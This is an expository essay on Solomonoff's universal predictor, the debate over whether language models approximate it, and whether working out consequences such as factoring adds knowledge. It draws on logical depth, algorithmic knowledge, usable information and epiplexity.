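Solomonoff's approach doesn't require us to pick a model. Suppose a reasoner sees a sequence of bits one at a time and has to predict the next one. The universal prior gives the beginning x of the sequence the weight

M(x) = the sum of 2<sup>−length(p)</sup> over all programs p whose output begins with x.

This is also the probability that the machine will print something that begins with x if it reads coin flips as its program. After seeing x, the reasoner gives a continuation y the weight

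M(y|x) = M(xy) / M(x),

where xy is x followed by y. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out, the weights of 0 and 1 as the next bit may add up to less than one. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so their weight goes to neither.

The reasoner updates by discarding programs that don't fit the data. Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. One has 10 bits and prints 01 forever, and the other has 20 bits and prints 01 five times followed by ones. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer, so the reasoner gives a probability of 1,024/1,025 that the next bit is 0. A 0 would rule out the longer program and a 1 would rule out the shorter, and in either case the reasoner would then be certain of the remaining program.

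The main argument for this predictor is a bound on its errors. Let μ be the true source of the data, which may be random as long as some program can calculate its probabilities, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, state the bound as follows, with the sum running over all steps t and E standing for the average over sequences drawn from μ:

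Σ E[(M(0|x<sub>1:t</sub>) − μ(0|x<sub>1:t</sub>))<sup>2</sup>] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) K(μ) + c.

In the proof, the program for μ contributes to the mixture, so M gives every sequence at least 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> times the probability that μ gives it, up to a constant factor. Encoding the data with M instead of μ therefore takes at most K(μ) extra bits plus a constant, however long the sequence is. By a standard inequality, the squared error at each step is at most ln 2 / 2 times the expected number of extra bits for that step. Adding up all the steps gives the bound.

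If K(μ) = 100, the total expected squared error over an endless sequence is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. Each error of at least 0.1 in the probability adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500. Each error of at least 0.5 adds at least 0.25, so the expected number of those is at most about 140.

### Why only observation can teach this reasoner

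The bits this reasoner has seen determine everything it expects. M(y|x) is a fixed number that already reflects everything every program will ever print, including programs that run for longer than the age of the universe. So the reasoner has nothing left to work out between observations.

For instance, if it had read enough digits of π, it would put nearly all its weight on programs that calculate π and would immediately be almost certain of the quadrillionth digit. If the detective reasoned this way, she would have named the culprit on Monday instead of working out who he was on Tuesday.

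Such a reasoner gains no knowledge by computing, because the ideal assumes that it has already done all the computing. This makes it logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of what it knows. One therefore can't use the ideal to show that working out consequences teaches nothing.

No program can be this reasoner either, because M is uncomputable. A program can only approximate M, for example by running all programs of up to L bits for T steps each and counting the ones whose output begins with x. As L and T grow, more programs finish and the estimates change, even though the data stay the same. So the claim that computing adds no knowledge holds for this reasoner, but not for the programs that approximate it.

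### Objections to the ideal

An argument made by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 helps to show that no computable predictor can fully replace M. For any predictor that a program can run, a second program can produce a sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the second program calculates the predictor's probability that the next bit will be 1, then outputs 1 if that probability is below a half and 0 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives more than a 50 percent chance to the bit that comes next. Its squared error is at least 0.25 at every step, so the total passes 35 after about 140 steps and keeps growing. No computable predictor can therefore have Solomonoff's guarantee for every computable source.

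Sterkenburg (2026) presents Solomonoff's approach as an attempt to meet two plausible demands about the computability of a universal predictor, and uses a generalised version of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails. Defenders can reply that an ideal doesn't have to be practical, and that some programs come closer to it the longer they run.

Like K, the universal prior depends on the machine, so a machine with a built-in instruction for a false theory gives that theory a large weight from the start. If K(μ) is 100 on another machine but 1,100 on this one, the bound on the total error rises from about 35 to about 380. The usual reply is that reasoners using the two machines will make nearly the same predictions once they have seen enough data, because both bounds are finite.

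These two replies are hard to combine. The reasoners come to agree because they use the full mixture, which no program can compute. Computable approximations to it need not agree, even in the long run, so a defender who relies on them can't guarantee that the choice of machine will stop mattering.

The choice of machine also matters to what counts as knowledge. If someone builds an encyclopaedia into the machine, the reasoner predicts the encyclopaedia's contents before seeing any data. One could call this knowledge or a lucky guess. The theory does not distinguish between the two because it does not include the reasoner's reasons for its predictions.

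The theory can't fill this gap by proving that shorter programs deserve more weight, because it assumes that they do. Some hope to fill it with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve preference, but Sterkenburg doubts that the theory gives the principle a foundation. A better reply is that the predictor is reliable because its error bound holds for every computable source, simple or complex. If knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, this may be enough. However, the reasoner can't tell when its large errors are over, because the bound depends on K(μ) and the reasoner doesn't know μ.

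Being almost certain is also different from knowing. Adriaans points out that testifying in court that John killed Mary is very different from testifying that he very probably did. He describes two conflicting principles. The first is that everything one has learned is knowledge, which would mean that nobody can learn a general law, since no number of white swans proves that all swans are white. The second is that everything one knows is something one has learned, which would make knowledge provisional, so it may turn out to be wrong. Solomonoff's reasoner fits the second principle, since it can become increasingly confident in a law but never rule out an exception.

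### Do language models approximate Solomonoff's predictor?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower its log-loss, the number of bits needed to encode the training text with the model's probabilities. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, notes that the success of networks trained this way has led to debate about the method's limits. Part of that debate is whether such models approximate Solomonoff's predictor.

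Wan and Mei argue that they do. For each text x, they construct programs that print x and then continue it. Each program contains the language model, a compressed version of x that the model can decode, the number of decoding steps and a random seed for the continuation. Summing 2<sup>−length</sup> over these programs gives a computable quantity, M̄(x). It can't exceed M(x), because the sum for M(x) also includes every other program that prints x. As training lowers the loss, the compressed text gets shorter and M̄(x) rises towards M(x).

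They then calculate the probabilities that M̄ gives to the next token after t tokens and find that they are about t<sup>2</sup>/(4(t + 1)<sup>2</sup>) times the language model's own. This factor is the same for every token, so it disappears once the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. (The 4 seems to come from a slip. The calculation adds two bits of overhead for every token, but the coding method needs only about two for the whole text.)

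Their theory also suggests that the most useful examples to put in a prompt are those that are hardest for the model. They tested this with four models of three to eight billion weights on three text-classification tasks, using ten examples each time. Hard examples gave higher accuracy than easy ones in all twelve comparisons, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This is useful advice, but the result offers little support for Solomonoff in particular, because many theories of learning would also predict that one learns more from difficult cases.

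The proof has a weakness too. Wan and Mei leave the language model out of the length of their programs by building it into the universal machine. A model with seven billion 16-bit weights takes up 112 billion bits, which are counted only in the additive constant. The same construction would give a lower bound on M even for a very bad predictor.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the central objection in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They argue that a rising lower bound need not come close to M, because the other programs that print x may still have most of the weight. They report that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper explicitly assumes that M̄ is close to M. Without that assumption, the calculation shows only that a predictor built from a language model makes the same predictions as the language model.

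Zenil and colleagues add that programs play no part in the training objective. The lowest possible loss comes from matching the distribution of the training text, whatever that distribution is. They accept that a network could still learn something like Solomonoff's method. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained networks on the output of randomly chosen programs, so matching the training data meant approximating a mixture over programs. Whether training on ordinary text has a similar effect is an empirical question.

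*LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, tried to test this with GPT-2, an early series of OpenAI's language models. Its author took 10,000 samples from an approximation to the universal prior and compared how well GPT-2 models of increasing size and some statistical predictors predicted them. The author still finds it unclear whether language models approximate Solomonoff's method or ["do something else"](the post) that happens to work reasonably well.

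### The measurements on 26 models

Zenil and colleagues tested 26 checkpoints, or saved versions, of openly available language models from five families, with 0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters. Nobody can calculate Solomonoff's full mixture, so they substituted a small collection of 177,591 simple rules for producing sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The simplest rules repeat a single digit and take 3.58 bits to describe. The most complex calculate each digit from the previous two and take 20.43 bits. Weighting by description length gives each of the simplest rules about 117,000 times the weight of each of the most complex.

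The baseline was the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often that digit has appeared so far and ignores how complex a rule is. A mixture that gives KT a weight of 0.10 assigns every sequence at least a tenth of the probability that KT does, so it never needs more than log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits more than KT to encode a sequence. In its worst case, a reference mixture built from the rules and KT needed 3.316 bits more than KT, just under this limit.

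The researchers read each language model's probabilities for the next digit and rescaled them so that the probabilities of the three digits added up to one. Every model exceeded the limit on its worst sequence of 24 digits. The best model, with 27 billion weights, needed 4.5 bits more than KT, the median model 36.5 more and the worst 128 more. An excess of 36.5 bits means that KT gave the sequence about 97 billion times as much probability as the model did.

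These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the limit of 3.32 bits depends on giving KT a weight of 0.10. In Solomonoff's own mixture, the weight depends on the length of KT's shortest program. If that program were 50 bits long, the mixture could fall about 50 bits behind KT, and the median model's result would be within that limit.

Whether the excess stops growing matters more, since a mixture that includes KT can fall behind it by at most a fixed amount. The researchers followed some models up to 256 digits. For the three closest to the limit, the excess levelled off at about 7 to 13 bits, as it would for a mixture that gave KT a smaller weight. For three others, it kept growing. That continued growth is the best evidence against the claim that language models in general share Solomonoff's guarantee, although the excess could still level off beyond 256 digits.

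In another test, Zenil and colleagues asked whether a model's predictions could come from any weighted mixture of the 177,591 rules. They rejected this in 80 of 91 cases, and most of the other 11 measurements were too noisy to decide. But Solomonoff's predictor would also fail this test, because it gives some weight to programs outside the collection. They note that any model not confined to these rules must fail.

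The researchers found no clear effect of model size. Larger models' predictions seemed to depend more on description length in one family and less in another. Part of the increase disappeared when the researchers put spaces between the digits. The rescaling also complicates the results, because it discarded up to 83 percent of a model's probability, which the model had assigned to tokens other than the three digits. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to these models, treated as predictors of digits in this format.

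So Wan and Mei haven't shown that language models come close to Solomonoff's predictor, and the measurements show that some models behave differently from it on simple sequences. Language models may still resemble it more loosely.

Language models often give better answers when they first write out intermediate steps. Wan and Mei attribute this to the longer sequence, which gives the predictor more time to converge on the true source. But their error bound assumes that the source produces the sequence, and the model writes the intermediate steps itself. The improvement comes from computation instead. Solomonoff's ideal predictor couldn't gain anything by reading its own output, because by definition it would already have taken every consequence into account.

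## Does working out a consequence add knowledge?

Multiplying two prime numbers, p and q, of 1,024 binary digits each takes about a million elementary steps by the school method. The product, N, has about 2,048 binary digits and no other prime factors, so it determines p and q. Suppose someone receives N but neither factor.

By the measures of algorithmic information theory, this person lacks almost no information. A short program can divide N by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder, then print the divisor and the result. The same program works for every N, so K(p,q|N) is at most a constant, perhaps a few hundred bits. There are about 2<sup>1,013.5</sup> primes of this length, so there are about 2<sup>2,026</sup> possible pairs. Nearly every pair has a complexity of about 2,026 bits, and N contains all of that information, up to small terms. Adding the factors to a memory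 that already contains N raises the memory's complexity by at most the constant.

Yet the program would need at least 2<sup>1,023</sup> divisions, and the very fast computer of the earlier example could take only about 2<sup>118</sup> steps in ten billion years. By a common rough estimate, the fastest known method, the number field sieve, would need 2<sup>112</sup> steps or more, which would take that computer over 160 million years. Nobody has proved that there is no faster method, and a large enough quantum computer could run one.

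Finding p and q can be useful. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, describes a form of encryption in which the secret key is the factorization of a large number. Reading a message takes an enormous amount of computing without the factors, but only a moment with them. The search for the factors therefore produces something valuable while adding almost no information, and the question is whether what it produces is knowledge.

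### The scandal of deduction

Many philosophers have held that deduction yields nothing new, because the premises already contain the conclusion. Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that no result of logical deduction goes "one iota beyond the information already contained in the initial assumptions" (quoted in D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008, *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*). He allowed that a theorem could be "psychologically new" to us.

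The theory that usually supports this view measures the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. Suppose a die has landed out of sight. "It's even" and "it's greater than four" together rule out everything except a six. The conclusion "it's a six" rules out the same five results, so its 2.6 or so bits of information were already in the premises. A statement that is true in every possible situation rules out nothing and carries zero bits. If we count arithmetic among such truths, "N = p × q" and every other correct answer in mathematics also carry zero bits.

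The theory gives an equally odd result for wrong answers. "N is prime" is false in every possible situation, so it rules out everything and carries infinite information. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who developed the theory, accepted this result for contradictions, explaining that they were measuring how much a sentence asserts, whether or not it is true.

Jaakko Hintikka called the result that deduction gives no new information the "scandal of deduction", after C. D. Broad, who had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy. Hintikka argued that deduction must give us new information in some sense, or there would be no point in logic and mathematics.

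Ludwig Wittgenstein blamed the problem on our notation. He thought that in a suitable notation we could see just by inspecting the sentences that a conclusion follows. Truth tables come close to this for propositional logic, which deals with simple sentences joined by words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". The table has a row for every combination of true and false, and an inference is valid if the conclusion is true in every row where all the premises are true.

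Propositional logic can express the factoring problem. Each simple sentence states that a particular binary digit of p or q is 1, and the premises are the rules of long multiplication, with N as the product and p as the smaller factor. These premises determine every digit of p and q. But a truth table for 2,048 unknown digits has 2<sup>2,048</sup> rows, so nobody could inspect them all.

D'Agostino and Floridi make this objection for propositional logic in general. Stephen Cook proved that a fast method for recognizing all valid propositional inferences would also solve a large class of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, it's strange to say that we already have information that no feasible procedure can extract.

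### Apparent possibilities

Hintikka tried to remove the scandal by distinguishing two kinds of information. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, he explains that a statement doesn't always show directly which possibilities it excludes. For example, it sounds possible for a village to have a barber who lives there and shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves, but it isn't, because he would have to shave himself if and only if he didn't. Surface information is what a statement carries if we count such merely apparent possibilities as open. Depth information is what it carries once we have eliminated them all. Deduction can increase surface information but never depth information.

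According to D'Agostino and Floridi, surface information grows when a step brings a new individual into the argument, much as a geometrical proof may need a line that isn't in the original figure. No general procedure can calculate depth information. Hintikka considered such measures "well-nigh absurd", since the concept of information should help us review what we know and what we don't. K has the same defect, because no general procedure can calculate it either.

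This account doesn't help with N, however. Hintikka regarded propositional inferences as trivial because a mechanical procedure can check them all, and his two kinds of information are the same for propositional sentences. On this measure, whoever deduces the digits of p from the rules of multiplication gains no information. A richer logic might give a different result for the same search, but then whether the finder learned anything would depend on how the problem was written down.

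D'Agostino and Floridi keep the idea of degrees of depth but define them differently. Suppose Anna took the bus or the train, and she didn't take the bus. It follows directly that she took the train. Suppose instead that she took the bus or the train, and that she is late if she took the bus and late if she took the train. To conclude that she is late, we have to suppose that she took the bus, see what follows, and then do the same for the train. The premises contain neither supposition. D'Agostino and Floridi call such temporary suppositions "virtual information", and they count an inference as uninformative only if it doesn't require any.

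Checking whether a conclusion follows without suppositions is easy, since the number of steps grows only with the square of the problem's length. Allowing one supposition inside another, up to a fixed depth, gives a stronger logic that takes more steps to check but is still feasible. As the permitted depth grows, these logics approach full classical propositional logic. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) propose an extension to first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some" and was the subject of Hintikka's account.

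This fits the factoring example well. Multiplying two known numbers requires no suppositions, because every digit of the result follows from digits we already have. To work backwards from N, we may have to suppose that a digit of p is 1, then suppose something about the next digit, and so on. If some fixed depth were enough for numbers of every length, factoring would be feasible, but nobody has found a feasible method.

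But this way of separating informative from uninformative inferences gives odd results. Long multiplication counts as uninformative however long it takes, so by this standard duck_master learned nothing by working out 384,384 × 20,201, while anyone who reasons that Anna must be late has learned something. The hierarchy separates kinds of reasoning by how quickly the computation they require can grow, and a long calculation without suppositions can still give an answer that nobody expected. *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) draws a more modest conclusion from the same work, that real reasoners with growing computing resources can approximate the ideal reasoner indefinitely.

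### What an agent's procedure can answer

Epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge, has the same difficulty, which it calls logical omniscience. In its standard model, an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. "N = p × q" is true in all of them, so every agent knows it. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, asks for an account of knowledge that allows for "people learning new things without leaving their armchairs". He rejects defining someone's knowledge as a list of the truths they know, without requiring the list to include their consequences, because this wouldn't explain how or why anyone knows the items on the list.

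Halpern and colleagues keep the standard notion but call it implicit knowledge. It helps someone designing a network of computers work out what a message could reveal. They add a second notion, algorithmic knowledge, for agents that have to act on what they know. Each agent has some data and an algorithm. Asked whether the agent knows a statement, the algorithm answers "Yes", "No" or "?", which means it can't tell. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the answer is "Yes". An algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when the agent has implicit knowledge of the statement, and "No" only when the agent doesn't.

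Suppose two agents receive the same encrypted message, and only one has the factors of N. Both have implicit knowledge of what the message says, because it follows from N and the encrypted text, but only the agent with the factors has algorithmic knowledge of it. The definition of algorithmic knowledge does not require an agent to know all the consequences of what it knows algorithmically, so it avoids logical omniscience.

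The algorithm has to be part of the agent's own state, not merely exist. For every N, there is a very fast program that contains the right factors and prints them, but it is useless to anyone who can't pick it out from some 2<sup>2,026</sup> similar programs that print other pairs.

Algorithmic knowledge also depends on time. An algorithm must answer within one round, the model's basic unit of time, and longer computations continue over several rounds. Someone who starts the number field sieve therefore gains algorithmic knowledge of the factors only when the sieve finds them. But whoever sets up the model chooses the length of a round, and if a round lasted a billion years, an agent with the fast computer and the sieve might count as knowing the factors from the start. Choi's definition of knowledge left a similar choice open. For N, the length of a round matters little, because any length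 between a second and a million years gives the same answer.

A worse problem is that, for mathematics, algorithmic knowledge captures whether an agent can produce an answer but not whether it has any justification for it. If a programmer guesses two factors correctly and makes the algorithm answer "Yes" to "N = p × q" without checking, the algorithm is still sound on this point, since the statement is true in every situation. The agent therefore has algorithmic knowledge of the factors, although its answer rests on luck.

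### Knowing how to find the answer

Aaronson argues that how much computation an answer takes is part of what we mean by knowing it. He takes an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can check that 43 × 37 is 1591, for instance by subtracting 3² from 40², but far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it's hard to say whether someone who can give only the first knows the factors.

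Aaronson suggests that knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge means having an internal procedure that can answer a large, perhaps unlimited, family of questions in a reasonable time, rather than having the answer to any single question. Choi's definition also requires an unlimited range of answers, but it doesn't limit the time. A time limit solves the puzzle about 1591, because someone can know a fast way to multiply without knowing a fast way to factor. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while factoring an n-digit number with the number field sieve takes very roughly 2 to the power of n<sup>1/3</sup>.

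Aaronson uses axioms that Alan Cobham proposed in 1965 to show that we can credit someone with every consequence of a set of axioms without making them able to compute everything, which would be omniscience in a new form. This is not obvious, because anyone who can do two things efficiently can presumably do one after the other, and enough such steps might seem to make every computation possible. Cobham's axioms start from simple operations such as addition and multiplication and allow combinations and a limited kind of repetition. Their consequences give exactly the functions that a program can compute in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length.

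Another of Aaronson's examples shows that K has little to do with this. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2<sup>43,112,609</sup> − 1. The phrase "the first prime after that one" specifies a larger prime, which a short program is certain to find eventually. The two numbers have almost the same K, yet nobody would have called the larger one a known prime. Aaronson explains the difference by noting that we have a fast algorithm that prints the digits of 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 for any k, but no comparably fast one that provably prints the first prime after it.

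Aaronson also raises two objections to his own proposal. First, one question can belong to many families. Telling quickly in one's head whether a large number is composite is generally hard, but 432,150 is easy because it ends in 0. So we also have to ask whether a person notices which family a question belongs to. Second, statements about growth don't strictly apply to a single case, such as a single N or ordinary chess. Perfect play in ordinary chess takes perhaps 10<sup>60</sup> steps, a fixed number, so the axioms alone don't explain why someone who knows the rules doesn't know the best moves. Aaronson replies that conclusions from growth rates usually hold in practice, and we can rely on them until a particular case turns out to be an exception. He admits that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience.

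### The work behind a result

These accounts distinguish having an answer from not having it, but they don't measure how much work the answer took. Logical depth, introduced by Charles Bennett, measures computing time instead of bits. According to an early description that *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes, a string's depth should reflect "the amount of computational work required to expose its buried redundancy".

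In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits. Any quick explanation of the object must therefore include at least s bits of unnecessary assumptions.

A record of a million coin flips is shallow because the program that quotes it is fast and can't be made much shorter. A million zeros are also shallow because a short loop prints them quickly. The digits of π are deeper because a near-shortest program has to calculate them. A program that quotes a million of them is fast but nearly a million bits longer than necessary. Bennett used the digits of π as an example, but they aren't very deep. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) points out that a program can compute them in polynomial time.

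Bennett's slow-growth law states that no fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process with random steps can do so only with low probability. The proof of the deterministic case resembles the one for K. Suppose f turns x into y in t steps. Attaching f to any fast program for x gives a program that prints y with only about t extra steps and is longer by K(f) bits plus a constant. If y is deep, this combined program is compressible by s bits. The added part can account for at most K(f) of them, plus a constant, so the rest must come from the program for x. Every fast program for x is therefore compressible, so x was already deep.

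So if y is d-deep with s bits of significance, x is about (d − t)-deep with s − K(f) bits, up to a constant. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) proves the law directly for infinite sequences, and *On the polynomial depth of various sets of random strings* (2010) proves versions for weaker kinds of depth and correspondingly simpler processes.

Depth can therefore grow far more during a closed run than K can. In ten billion years, the fast computer could add only about 130 bits of complexity but up to about 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> steps of depth, and doubling the running time doubles the limit on depth. But a long run doesn't guarantee a deep result. The program that counts to 2<sup>1000</sup> runs for an immense time, yet a much faster program could print the same final number.

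A program can also gain depth quickly from input. Bennett compares a flask of sterile nutrient with the same flask after someone adds a single bacterium. The bacterium contains the results of a long evolution, so the culture grows mostly by copying and adds little depth. Likewise, a program can download in a second a table that took years to calculate. This doesn't break the law, because the source was already deep.

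Depth alone does not measure the work of factoring N. A program that contains N verbatim is fast and only about 22 bits longer than the shortest program for N, apart from a constant, so N is shallow at any significance much above that. A program that contains p and q and multiplies them is just as short and almost as fast, so the memory is still shallow after the search. All the work went into finding the factors from N, and anyone who started with the factors could have skipped it.

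Bennett's notion of relative depth captures this. He calls y deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x is slow. The only short programs we know for computing the factors p and q from N are slow. A program that included p would be fast, but about a thousand bits longer. If no short and fast method exists, the factors are deep relative to N even though neither is deep by itself. After the search, the program can recover both factors from memory with a single division.

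We can also measure the gain in bits. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) describes a related measure, computational depth, which is K<sup>t</sup>(x) − K(x), where K<sup>t</sup>(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. In the version conditional on N, K(p,q|N) is a constant, but the known programs that print the factors p and q in a feasible time have to contain several hundred bits of p. Finding the factors removes that difference. Epiplexity and accessible information are later attempts to measure information for observers with limited time.

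Depth measures work, which can produce errors, so it is not a measure of knowledge. Adding one to every entry in a table that took centuries to calculate makes every entry wrong but hardly changes the table's depth. A telephone directory contains a great deal of knowledge but is probably shallow.

### Only made explicit

A defender of the claim can accept all this and reply that the search only made explicit what the holder of N already had. This concedes a lot, because truth was the only one of the four properties of knowledge from epistemology that was there from the beginning. "N = p × q" was true before anyone found the factors, but the holder of N didn't believe it because they had never considered that pair. They also had no reason to prefer it to the other 2<sup>2,026</sup> or so pairs, whereas one multiplication now confirms it. They couldn't use it to read a message either.

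Two computers can differ in this way too, when both have N and only one has its factors. Computers that exchange encrypted messages depend on that difference. Although Hempel would call the difference psychological, it concerns what a system can do in a given time, whether or not the system has a psychology.

The word "only" would support the argument if making something explicit were always trivial. It is trivial in Hempel's own example, the step from "this figure is a right triangle" to "this figure is a triangle". But he extended the point to all of mathematics, including the Pythagorean theorem, without considering how much work a proof can take. Michael Dummett, whom D'Agostino and Floridi also quote, objected that on this view mathematics would be "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". Using "only" to argue that nobody learns anything from a proof assumes that knowledge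 is the same as information content, which is what the defender needs to show.

The reply is right about evidence, because the search gives its user no information about the world that N didn't already imply, as the non-growth theorems require.

The defender can also point out that we count some unstated consequences as knowledge. As Aaronson notes, most people have never thought about whether 83,190 is composite but will agree at once that it is. It would be pedantic to insist that they didn't know it until someone asked. There is no sharp boundary between such cases and those that require real work, but factoring N clearly requires real work. If having N were enough to know its factors, publishing N would reveal the key.

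## What changes when the knower has limited computing time?

A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. The seed and the generator's code together describe the output completely, so its K is at most 256 bits plus a constant. But cryptographers believe that, with the best generators, nobody who sees only the output can tell it from a billion coin flips in any feasible time.

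Trying all 2<sup>256</sup> seeds would distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, but that is as infeasible as trying every key of a good cipher. The formal definition also rules out cleverer methods, by requiring that no polynomial-time program accept the generator's outputs noticeably more often than it accepts coin flips. Equivalently, no such program can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as multiplying two large primes seems to be.

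Adding a time limit to K doesn't help here. The time-bounded complexity K<sup>t</sup>, which counts only programs that finish within t steps, did reflect the work of factoring N. But the generator is fast, so K<sup>t</sup> of its output is still at most 256 bits plus a constant for any t that gives the generator time to finish. The observer's difficulty is finding that short program, and K<sup>t</sup> limits only how long a program runs.

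### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from what the observer can do. Suppose someone wants to predict Y from X. Their predictive family, V, is the set of prediction rules they are able to use. Each rule turns a value of X, or no input at all, into probabilities for Y, and the family must let them ignore X if they want to. H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X) is the average number of bits it takes to encode Y with the best rule in the family, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the same average when the rule gets no input. The usable information from X to Y is the difference:

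I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y|X).

If V contains every possible rule, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a restricted family it can be much smaller. Let X be two fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose each rule in V can use only one of the flips. Either flip alone leaves Y at fifty-fifty, so the usable information is zero, even though the pair determines Y and the mutual information is one bit. If a program then replaces the first flip with Y, the observer can read Y from the first position, and the usable information becomes one bit.

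So processing can increase usable information, and this small case needs no unproved assumption about cryptography. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, from which a human reader can learn almost nothing about the sender's plans until a program decrypts them. Usable information also depends on direction. If V contains all polynomial-time rules and h is a one-way function, then X has far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) has about X.

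Xu and colleagues misleadingly describe this as invalidating the data-processing inequality. The inequality concerns Shannon's measure, which is one bit both before and after the processing in the coin example. *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately says that a new feature of the data creates no information but can make existing information more usable. In most cases of interest, the family includes every fixed guess about Y, and the usable information then can't exceed Shannon's mutual information. If X is independent of Y, the usable information is zero for any family, so X can't help predict a hidden coin.

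One problem is that the definition always credits the observer with the best rule in V, however hard that rule is to find. Suppose someone intercepts messages that are all encrypted with the same secret key. If V is the family of all fast programs, it includes one with the key built in, so the messages count as fully usable even to someone who doesn't know the key. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their example by taking V to be a class of rules for processing ordinary language. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* similarly objects that V-entropy limits the time for using a model but not the time for finding it.

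### Separating structure from apparent noise

*From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published by Marc Finzi and colleagues in January 2026, discusses two paradoxes besides the one about deterministic processing. The first is that language models predict English text better forwards than backwards, although in classical information theory the total information in x and y doesn't depend on which comes first. The second is that models trained to predict data sometimes learn things that the process that produced the data never used, although it seems that such a model can at best match that process. The paper traces all three to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing time.

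Their remedy is a two-part code with a time limit. Let X be a random variable whose values are n-bit strings, such as a whole data set. A permitted model is a program P that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any such string and also draw random samples. Among these programs, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E stands for the average over X. The second term is the average number of bits it takes to encode the data with P. The epiplexity S<sub>T</sub>(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H<sub>T</sub>(X) is the second term for P*. The first is meant to measure structure that the observer can learn, and the second is whatever still looks random to them.

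The table shows how the split works by giving each measure, in bits, for a billion coin flips and for the generator's output from a random seed. All entries hold up to a constant, and those for the generator assume it is secure.

| Measure | Coin flips | Generator's output |
|---|---|---|
| K (of a typical string) | 1 billion | at most 256 |
| K<sup>t</sup>, with time to run the generator | 1 billion | at most 256 |
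| Shannon entropy | 1 billion | at most 256 |
| Time-bounded entropy | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Epiplexity | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two rows treat the strings alike, as a real observer has to.

The proof uses a test built from any fast model P of n-bit strings. The test accepts a string x if P encodes it in at least t bits fewer than n. P's probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2<sup>n−t</sup> strings can pass, and coin flips pass with a probability of at most 2<sup>−t</sup>. The generator's outputs can pass only very slightly more often, or else the test would distinguish them from coin flips. Adding up these chances for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on shows that P saves at most about one bit on average. A trivial model that treats all strings as equally likely does nearly as well, so a longer program doesn't save enough bits to justify its length, and the epiplexity is constant.

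The same time limit fixes the flaw that made sophistication count nearly a whole encyclopaedia as noise. The flaw came from a 50-bit model, which the limit rules out because calculating its probabilities would mean running an astronomical number of programs.

But the result about the generator holds only if the seed is random. If X is a single output from a fixed seed, a program containing that seed predicts every bit, and the total falls to 256 bits plus a constant. The researchers say that their single limit covers both finding a model and using it. This is true of their measurements, in which the program repeats the training run. But the definition limits only how long P runs, and it counts the length of a secret key in bits, not the computation needed to find it.

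The theory also guarantees very little structure. Assuming one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that for some random variables epiplexity grows at least in proportion to log n, which is only about 30 for strings of a billion bits. They acknowledge that this bound is far below what they measure in natural data, so the case for large amounts of learnable structure depends on experiments.

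### Reading epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers use neural networks as models. Counting the bits needed to store a network's weights directly would overstate the information in them, because most weights can be compressed heavily. The researchers instead estimate how many bits it takes to describe the network's training.

Their simpler method is called prequential coding. A network encodes each new piece of data using its current probabilities, then trains on it. The sum of these code lengths covers both the data and the final network. Subtracting the final network's code length for the same data leaves an estimate of the code length for the network alone. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. For example, if a network reads four batches of a million tokens with average losses of 8, 6, 5 and 5 bits per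 token, and the final network needs 5 bits per token, the estimate is 3 million + 1 million = 4 million bits. Coin flips give an area of zero because the loss never falls, and a simple repeating pattern gives a small area because the loss falls at once.

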